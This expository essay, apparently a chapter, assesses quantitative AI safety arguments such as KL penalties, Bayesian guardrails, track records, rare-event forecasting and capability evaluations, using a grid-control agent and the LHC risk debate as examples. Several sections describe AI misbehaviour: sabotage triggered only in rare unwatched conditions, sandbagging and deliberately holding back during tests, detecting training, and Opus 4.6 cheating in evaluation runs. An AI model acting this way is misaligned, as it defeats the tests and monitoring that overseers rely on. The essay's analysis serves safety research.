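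During reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers and subtract a penalty for its divergence from an earlier version, which they had trained only to predict text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the ideal result of this training:

new probability = earlier probability × e^(reward/λ) / *Z*,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.2, no answer can become more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as before. This would be nearly as good as the quantilizer's bound for *q* = 0.01.

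But real training only approximates the ideal, and a limit on the divergence alone guarantees much less. Because the divergence is an average, an agent can behave normally most of the time and depart enormously from the baseline on one kind of action. If the baseline has a 10⁻⁹ probability of causing a collapse, a limit of 4.6 nats allows an agent whose probability is about 25%. The quantilizer has the same divergence, but its probability of causing a collapse is at most one in ten million. A limit of 20.7 nats would allow an agent that is certain to cause a collapse.

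### When the baseline is a learned imitation

A KL limit rules out any action the baseline never takes, because an agent that could take it would have an infinite divergence from the baseline. But in language model training the baseline is a program that imitates people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can make the limit unreliable.

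Suppose operators never open line 8 in a storm. The imitator's training data includes too few storms to rule this action out, so the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that opens the line in one storm out of 1,000 has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operators. Training makes the imitator a good predictor of the operators, and the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, but the agent can still be far from the operators.

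The main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. Under one hypothesis, the operators carry on as they always have. Under another, they do so until demand first exceeds 30,000 megawatts, and then do whatever earns the agent the most reward. No data from before that day can distinguish the two. The second hypothesis takes longer to describe, so an ideal imitator assigns it a lower but nonzero probability. If its description is 100 bits longer, it gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight, and switching to the reward-maximising behaviour adds about 100 × ln 2, or 69 nats, to the agent's divergence from the imitator. This is added only once, because after the switch the imitator predicts that the new behaviour will continue.

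An average divergence of 0.001 nats per decision adds up to 526 nats over a year, several times what the switch requires. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. More training data hardly helps, because it only makes the simplest unprecedented event slightly more complex, and that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

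They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the baseline. When the agent's total divergence from the baseline was limited to 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either. Empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the unmodified Mixtral to this agent 89% of the time.

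Even with a limit of 10 nats, the agent was often silent. The baseline shows a behaviour that uses the full 10 nats about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. The result was harmless, and they concede that current models are too weak to test the theory directly. The theorem also concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run. Still, the experiment shows an agent staying within a fairly tight limit while behaving unlike the people the baseline imitates.

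A quantilizer built on an imitator has the same problem. If the probability of a collapse is one in a million under the imitator but one in a billion under the operators, the bound for *q* = 0.01 becomes one in 10,000 per decision, which is useless over a year of decisions.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the operators. If operators never open line 8 in a storm under one of these hypotheses, the imitator gives that action zero probability in a storm. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. These requests become rare over time. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an agent close to this imitator is also close to the operators. However,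 nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and a grid agent might ask for help in an emergency that leaves no time for an answer.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same pessimism to predictions of harm. Their guardrail estimates the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. One member is right, and nobody knows which, but the true chance of harm can't be higher than the most worried member's estimate.

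Say the guardrail has three theories of how the grid will respond to a command:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in a billion |
| B | 9% | 1 in a million |
| C | 1% | 1 in 10 |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is about one in 1,000. If C is true, this is a hundred times too low. The most cautious prediction, one in ten, is a valid bound whichever theory is true.

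A guardrail that listened to every conceivable theory would block everything, so it has to drop the least plausible ones. It keeps a theory only if its plausibility is at least a fraction *α* of the combined plausibility of that theory and all the more plausible ones. With *α* = 0.05, the guardrail drops C, and the bound falls to one in a million. Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, provided that

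*α* < *δ* × starting plausibility of the true theory.

If the true theory starts with a probability of 1% and engineers accept a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails, *α* has to be below 10⁻⁸. The guardrail must then account for some theories that are about a hundred million times less plausible than the leading ones, and at least one of them will probably predict disaster.

Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options and tried to earn a high reward, but a reward above a threshold set off an explosion. With a small *α*, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so the agent rarely set off explosions but earned little. With *α* close to 1, the guardrail rejected few options, and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories.

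This method takes the worst theory from a list, whereas the physicists in the ignition argument took the worst value for an unknown number within a well-tested theory. The method therefore needs no governing theory, but the true theory has to be on the list. Nobody can write such a list for a grid and the people who run it. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to compute the bound efficiently and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a guardrail that is itself a trained model.

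### The Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. Its main project is the Scientist AI, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025. LawZero describes the Scientist AI as a system that understands and predicts the world without caring how events turn out, and expects to use it as a guardrail for AI agents.

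*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting most training texts as reports of what somebody claimed, so that the predictor learns to explain people's statements instead of imitating them. The training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail would withhold any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the probability of a specified harm by too much.

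Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, one that causes harm despite the guardrail because it underestimates the danger in many answers. The central theorem bounds the probability of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by accuracy, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were 10⁻¹² and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

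Bengio and colleagues illustrate why *R* might be tiny with the example of a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users by giving each of them 100 dangerous replies. For this to happen, the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%.

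The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra once one assumes that *C* exists. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either directly in practice. Tests could reveal that *R* is too large by turning up many dangerous predictors, but they couldn't confirm that it is small. Bengio and colleagues also state what rewriting the training texts should achieve but don't supply a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

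The argument leaves out misuse and isolated honest mistakes, so it wouldn't cover a single false sentence that misleads a grid operator. It also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is doubtful during a blackout. Small increases in risk can also add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the natural logarithm of the odds of a collapse by 0.01, and these increases were additive, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, from one in a billion to about one in 45,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to establish separately how the risks of many answers combine.

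LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could learn to tell two kinds of disturbance apart. One kind resembles a technique that some developers use only in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. If so, it would be riskier to infer any model's behavior in use from its behavior in training.

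### Low stakes and retraining

A developer can also accept that the AI will make errors, and use it only where no single error is disastrous. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on this low-stakes argument. Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before the developer retrains the system on its errors, and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal,

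total loss compared with an ideal system ≤ constant × *ρ* × *k* × √*T*.

Suppose the worst decision costs $1,000, the developer retrains after every 100 decisions, and the constant is 1. Over 525,600 decisions, the loss is at most about $72 million, compared with $526 million if every decision were as bad as possible. Four times as many decisions would double the bound, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls as the system learns.

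The training signal is the difficult part when the system knows more than its judges. Buhl and colleagues propose debates between two copies of the system, judged by a person. They hope that honesty is the winning strategy, because each copy can point out the other's false claims. They apply this to an AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy advises the staff but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time and sends back a report, after which the developers reset the data centre.

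Buhl and colleagues' safety case rests on four claims: training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, a system that plays this well makes few errors, retraining keeps the error rate low during use, and errors this rare can't cause unacceptable harm. Each claim could fail. The system might deliberately avoid trying certain good arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. A dishonest copy might build an argument whose flaw neither copy can find. The human judges might be wrong. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet, but they hope better techniques will change this.

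Even a perfect version would not cover irreversible events, because retraining corrects the system only after an error. If a grid collapse costs $100 billion, the same formula gives a bound of about $7 quadrillion, which is too high to rule anything out. A low error rate doesn't solve this either, because an agent that errs in 0.1% of its decisions still makes about 526 errors a year, and the first could cause the collapse.

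Frequent retraining does not remove the need for low stakes. If engineers retrained the grid agent every night, it would still make 1,440 decisions between retrainings, and forty steps of 50 megawatts are enough to use up the region's reserve. The engineers could add hard limits that prevent any day's decisions from bringing down the grid. The argument would then apply, but the limits would rule out the collapse, and retraining would only reduce the smaller losses.

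## What a record without disaster can bound

If an AI runs for a long time without a serious error, that record may be evidence of safety. Particle physicists have used a clean record billions of years long to argue that a new machine would not destroy the Earth.

### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at up to 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). Before it started in 2008, critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and swallow it. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the collisions are far too weak to create a black hole, but they might be strong enough if space has extra dimensions.

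At first, physicists answered such fears with theory. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts that in 1999 they said no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. In 2003 a CERN group argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. A year later, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation cast doubt on it. Johnson, a legal scholar, thinks this pattern could be a sign of research aimed at a fixed result, and notes that the experts who assessed the risk had ties to CERN.

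CERN's next review, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, relied much more on nature's record. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly protons and heavier nuclei, that constantly hit the Earth. To match an LHC collision, one that strikes a stationary proton needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Some 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ rays with at least this energy hit each square centimetre every second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and an age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so

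number of hits = (5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10²².

About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors. Cosmic rays striking the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so its equivalent is about a billion programmes, and Ellis and colleagues put the total for the visible universe at 10³¹. Many of these collisions were more energetic than any the LHC can produce.

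### Black holes too slow to escape

In the LHC, two protons meet head-on, so a black hole they create could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray, by contrast, hits a particle at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. If so, the Earth's survival under cosmic rays is not evidence that slow black holes are harmless.

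In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano set out to close this gap without assuming that black holes evaporate. Ordinary matter slows electrically charged black holes, so the Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV and the Sun would stop heavier ones. But a neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity, so it would hit roughly one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it.

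Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. They listed eight that are dense enough to stop a neutral black hole and have magnetic fields weak enough to let cosmic rays in. These stars are between 100 million and 2.5 billion years old.

A black hole's growth depends on the distance at which gravity would change from its familiar form to the stronger, extra-dimensional one. Nobody knows this distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star:

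- If the distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to harm the Earth.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed the white dwarfs within a few million years.

The two ranges overlap by a factor of 13, so there is no value at which the Earth is in danger but the white dwarfs survive. This bounding argument is much like the one about igniting the atmosphere, except that it relies on observed stars instead of a second physical barrier.

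In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson points out that the argument depends on eight particular stars, and that CERN's review gave considerably stronger assurances than Giddings and Mangano had. A CERN committee called the review's work "proof". The argument also has to be repeated for stronger machines, as Bethe had insisted for stronger bombs. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (2016), Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated it for a proposed successor to the LHC and could exclude charged stable black holes. To match a 100 TeV collision, a cosmic ray needs about 50 times as much energy as for the LHC, and such rays are much rarer.

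### Our own survival as evidence

The white dwarfs also matter because the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose something destroys planets at random, each after a billion years on average. Only about one planet in 90 would last 4.5 billion years, but everyone who wondered about the danger would live on one of the survivors. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, call this an observation selection effect. They note that our survival doesn't even seem to rule out a catastrophe that sterilises the average cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years.

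The remedy is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. No other planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole, and astronomers see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

The survival of other stars can't tell us how rare vacuum decay is. In this hypothetical event, empty space itself drops to a lower energy, and the change spreads at the speed of light, so nobody would survive to see it destroy another star. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once per billion years. They assumed that natural particle collisions would trigger a disaster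 at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, which gave an annual risk from accelerators of at most 10⁻¹².

Adrian Kent rejected Tegmark and Bostrom's argument in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). If catastrophes destroy only planets that already exist, and at a constant rate, a late planet is as likely to survive its first few billion years as an early one, so its formation date is no evidence of that rate. Kent is right about black holes and asteroids, but vacuum decay could destroy a region before its planets formed, and Tegmark and Bostrom need the argument mainly for that case in their extended paper. Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions it drops to 10, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that the chance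 of a flaw in the argument is much larger than figures this small.

Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only through new technology, so their bound does not apply to AI. A power grid that collapsed for months would leave plenty of witnesses, so selection distorts the grid agent's record much less. Some selection remains, because companies tend to withdraw a product after a disaster. The agents still on the market would then all have clean records, including those that had just been lucky.

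### The rule of three

The cosmic-ray argument has an enormous number of trials to draw on. With fewer trials, it matters exactly how much a clean record can show. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* clean trials, therefore,

95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

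If the true risk were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. For the grid agent, the rule gives these bounds:

| Time without a collapse | Clean decisions | Bound per decision | Bound on the average number of collapses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 525,600 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 |
| 10 years | 5.3 million | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 |
| 5,700 years | 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 |
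| 3 million years | 1.6 trillion | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.000001 |

After one year without a collapse, the engineers cannot rule out an average of three collapses a year. They would need 5,700 years without a collapse to show that the risk is below 10⁻⁹ per decision.

A thousand grids using the same agent could collect 5,700 years of experience in less than six years, but only if their failures were independent. The copies would share the same flaws, so a situation that causes one to fail may cause them all to fail on the same day.

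### Ultra-reliable software

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed using a language model to run a power grid. Civil aviation requires some critical systems to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. This requirement isn't excessive, because even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

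They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from *t*₀ hours of operation without a failure. In their model,

chance of another *t* hours without a failure = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours without failing. After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Even odds of lasting another billion hours would require first watching it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

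An observer can start with a more favourable opinion but needs grounds for it, which the developer's track record might provide. If all of a company's *n* earlier products reached the required reliability, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next one will at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. They found that combining such evidence with tests increases confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

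Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait an average of 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure records of six programs and found that the last fault needing repair would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure.

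Butler and Finelli noted that testers can reach extreme reliability figures if a system handles few inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. The grid agent makes only one decision a minute. If a simulated decision took ten seconds, 10,000 copies running in parallel would complete three billion decisions in five weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. A simulator for the grid agent would have to include storms, false alarms and tired operators in realistic proportions, and it would still omit any kind of failure that none of its designers had thought of.

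### Forecasts of rare outputs

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it usually refuses may produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability.

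They found that the highest elicitation probability among *n* requests grows in a regular way:

−ln(highest probability among *n* requests) ≈ *c* / *n*ᵏ.

The method estimates the constants *c* and *k* from the ten most dangerous requests in a small test, then extrapolates to larger numbers of requests. Suppose the highest probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁹ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 requests and about one in 460 for 100,000. A developer could therefore forecast harmful answers even if every answer in the test was harmless.

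Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000.

This is impressive for a forecast, but it is not an upper bound. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, and its average log-scale error corresponds to a factor of about 50. The formula can also fail if the small test contains no example of the most dangerous kind of request. The method assumes users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, which excludes attackers who learn from their failures.

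In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) worked with the models' internals. They chose outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, established the true values by running each model more than four billion times, and then tried to estimate them with only 65,536 runs.

Their more successful approach was importance sampling, in which the researchers choose inputs that make the rare output likely, then correct for that choice. Suppose the output occurs once in 100 runs on the chosen inputs, and the inputs responsible are ten million times as common there as in normal use. The estimate for normal use is then 1/100 × 1/10,000,000, or 10⁻⁹. But if the search finds no input that produces the output, the estimate is likely to be zero, which is the most dangerous mistake for a safety argument.

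The alternative avoids the search. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split it into two parts and treated the parts as independent. They could then pair every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling, but both were more accurate than ordinary testing. The models had at most four layers, the inputs were random strings of tokens, and the "event" was a single output token.

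*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of inputs reach the first warning level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, then the ninth level has a probability of 10⁻⁹, but each step needs only a modest number of samples. The target is still one specific token. Nobody can write the grid agent's disastrous advice as a token, so such methods would first need a program that recognises it.

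### What weeks of public use can show

AI developers already use clean records as evidence. In early 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning actions of its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

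Those weeks are good evidence against frequent and obvious failures. But by the rule of three, a month without a catastrophe cannot rule out an average of up to three a month. Counting conversations instead gives the same result. A billion harmless conversations bound the risk at three in a billion per conversation, but the next billion may take only another month, and the bound still allows an average of three catastrophes in that month. A claim that the risk over the coming year is very low therefore has to rest mainly on other evidence, and METR did treat the public record as only one of several considerations.

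Sabotage can also take a long time to show. Anthropic's report considers, for example, a model that hides a weakness in software or corrupts the training data of its successors. Either could happen during a month with no apparent problems.

The record also depends on someone noticing failures. If observers notice a fraction *d* of them, the rule becomes

95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*).

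METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. If only monitoring can reveal a failure, 10% coverage makes the bound ten times weaker than full coverage would. Few people would notice a false sentence that a grid operator ignored, although everyone would notice a collapse of the grid.

### New models and deliberate restraint

Even a long, well-monitored record applies only to the model that produced it. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that it was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals. METR thought the changes in scale and training were too large to draw strong assurance from the older model's behaviour. While measuring the models' abilities, METR had found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways.

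If a power company replaced the grid agent every six months, no version would make more than about 263,000 decisions, and even a clean record could not rule out an average of six collapses a year. The company could combine the records of successive versions, but only by assuming that each new version is no more dangerous than the old ones. The physicists' record included cosmic-ray collisions more violent than the LHC's, but developers usually release a new model because it can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

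The rule of three also assumes that failures happen by chance. A model with a harmful goal might hold back whenever it suspects a test, or misbehave so rarely that tests are unlikely to catch it. If it misbehaves in one decision out of a million, a test of 10,000 decisions has only a 1% chance of including an instance, while ten million decisions in real use will almost certainly include one. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out this strategy. The model did poorly, but Anthropic put little trust in the result because it believed the test had not brought out the model's full ability.

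Longer testing would eventually catch a model that misbehaves at random, but it may never catch one that misbehaves only in a particular situation. Suppose the agent would sabotage the grid only during a severe storm, with two major lines already out of service and nobody in the control room able to intervene. If these conditions have not yet occurred together, *n* is zero for the only situation that matters, however many millions of decisions the agent has made.

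## What tests reveal about the most a model can do

An agent that would sabotage the grid only during a severe storm could pass years of behavioral tests. Developers can try to avoid this problem by testing what a model can do instead of what it tends to do. If the model fails at a harmful task even when skilled people try hard to make it succeed, whether it would attempt the task hardly matters. This is another inability argument, but the evidence for the capability ceiling is test results instead of the network's design or training data.

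### From a harmful task to an easier one

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues published a template of the argument for cyberattacks. In general form, it has five steps:

1. List the ways the model could cause a catastrophe, and the tasks each would require.
2. For each task, choose a proxy, a safer and easier task that any model capable of the real one could also do.
3. Try as hard as possible to make the model succeed at the proxy. This effort is called elicitation.
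4. Set the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for whatever the evaluators missed.
5. If the model stays below the pass mark, infer that it can't do the real thing.

The argument could cover the grid agent's advice to operators but not its commands, because the agent can obviously send bad commands. Engineers might put volunteers in a simulated control room and instruct the agent to trick them into opening the wrong line. If the agent fails in every trial, the engineers infer that it couldn't trick a real operator into a disastrous mistake.

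That inference fails if the proxy is harder than the real task in some way nobody considered. For example, volunteers who know someone may try to trick them are probably more suspicious than an operator at the end of a night shift.

### GPT-4 Turbo with better tools

The third step can go badly wrong too. In 2024, researchers used the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark to test whether language models could exploit buffer overflows, programming errors that let data spill into other parts of memory, where it can change what a program does. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, exploited 5% of them. Later that year, Google's Project Naptime gave the same model tools such as a debugger. The model then exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

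A developer who had decided that a model becomes dangerous at 50% would have reported a tenfold safety margin after the first test, even though the model was already well past that point.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* to argue that tests give only lower bounds on ability. A model that succeeds certainly has the ability, but a failure may be due to a lack of ability, a poor prompt, missing tools or too little further training. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have got the most out of a model. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might also pick up what it lacks from examples in its prompt.

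Nobody could have learned from the 5% alone how much better the model would do with other tools. Today's evaluators know that the first test was weak and that they should provide a debugger, but they still can't tell how much better a model would do with tools that don't exist yet.

Still, a test that finds nothing provides some evidence of safety. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that their tests would reveal the ability nine times out of ten if it exists. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%, which is a useful reduction but still far above one in a million.

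### How sensitive a test has to be

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, express the problem mathematically. They place all dangerous abilities on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous the model is. They assume that no test ever overstates the danger, so the estimate is either correct or too low. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, then

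chance of detecting nothing above level *y* = e^(−*k* × (true level − *y*)),

where *k* measures how sensitive the tests are.

Say the model is at level 5, and the developer has promised to stop at level 4. With *k* = 2, the tests miss the crossing 14% of the time and understate the danger by half a level on average. With *k* = 0.5, they miss it 61% of the time and understate the danger by 1.8 levels.

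Someone who knew *k* could turn the lower bound into an upper one. The chance of missing everything in the top 3/*k* levels is e⁻³, or 5%, so

95% upper bound on the true level = highest level detected + 3/*k*.

The developer would have to add 1.5 levels to the test result if *k* = 2, and six levels if *k* = 0.5. Barnett and Thiergart's claim is too strong in principle, because tests of known sensitivity do show the most a model is likely to be able to do. But Bova and colleagues concede that the sensitivity of real tests is usually hard to quantify. To measure sensitivity directly, evaluators need models whose true ability they already know.

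### Hidden skills that training brings back

Researchers can create such models by hiding a skill on purpose. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" language models, which did a task well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

Training on a few high-quality demonstrations of a task was often enough to recover the hidden skill fully. Training on one hidden skill could also bring back others, even those locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning could still often recover a skill without demonstrations.

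In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a tougher version, a game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. However, training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity matters little for an inability argument, which only needs to establish the most a model can do.

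These experiments are the best evidence that elicitation can work, but they have two limits. The researchers had hidden the skills themselves, and if a model learned through ordinary training to hold back, that behaviour might be harder to undo. The evaluators also needed demonstrations, or at least a way to recognise success. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can demonstrate a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

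That objection is weaker for hacking than they suggest. A program can check whether an attack works, so developers can reward success without showing the model how to achieve it. But they have nothing to reward if the model deliberately fails every time, and no program can check whether a message would have misled a tired grid operator.

### What evaluators can do that attackers can't

The inability argument is easier to defend for misuse than for autonomous harm. To rule out misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of a model than any attacker will, even if that is less than the most it can do. They can test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or train the model for the dangerous task. If they fail with these advantages, an attacker with only a chat window will probably fail too.

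Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, but think that current evaluations fall far short of it. Evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights, because attackers can then retrain the model too. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state's intelligence service, whose abilities are secret. Attackers also have more time, because they can keep trying new tools for as long as the model is available, whereas a company may test it for a few weeks before release.

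A model acting autonomously might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out. To rule out autonomous harm, evaluators therefore need to do more than outperform human attackers at drawing out the model's abilities.

### How large a buffer developers leave

Developers add a safety buffer to cover what their tests miss. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, measured this buffer in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Its warning tests were meant to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, and the company planned to test again after every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in further training.

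Anthropic chose a sixfold buffer because it exceeds the fourfold growth allowed between tests. If a model just misses the warning level at one test and grows fourfold before the next, it will still be a factor of 1.5 short of the danger level. Anthropic therefore based the buffer on its testing schedule, not on a measurement of how much the tests miss.

It also has little to do with the kind of error revealed in the GPT-4 Turbo case, where the model went from 5% to 100% with no further training. A tenfold gain, such as the one early reasoning models reportedly brought on some tests, would exceed a sixfold buffer if it arrived between two tests.

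The buffer also depends on the assumption that a model acquires milder, detectable abilities before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart note that the two could appear together, for example if one improvement in training produces both. A wider buffer would not help then, because there would be no warning to act on. They add that later policies from Anthropic and OpenAI still implicitly depend on such a buffer.

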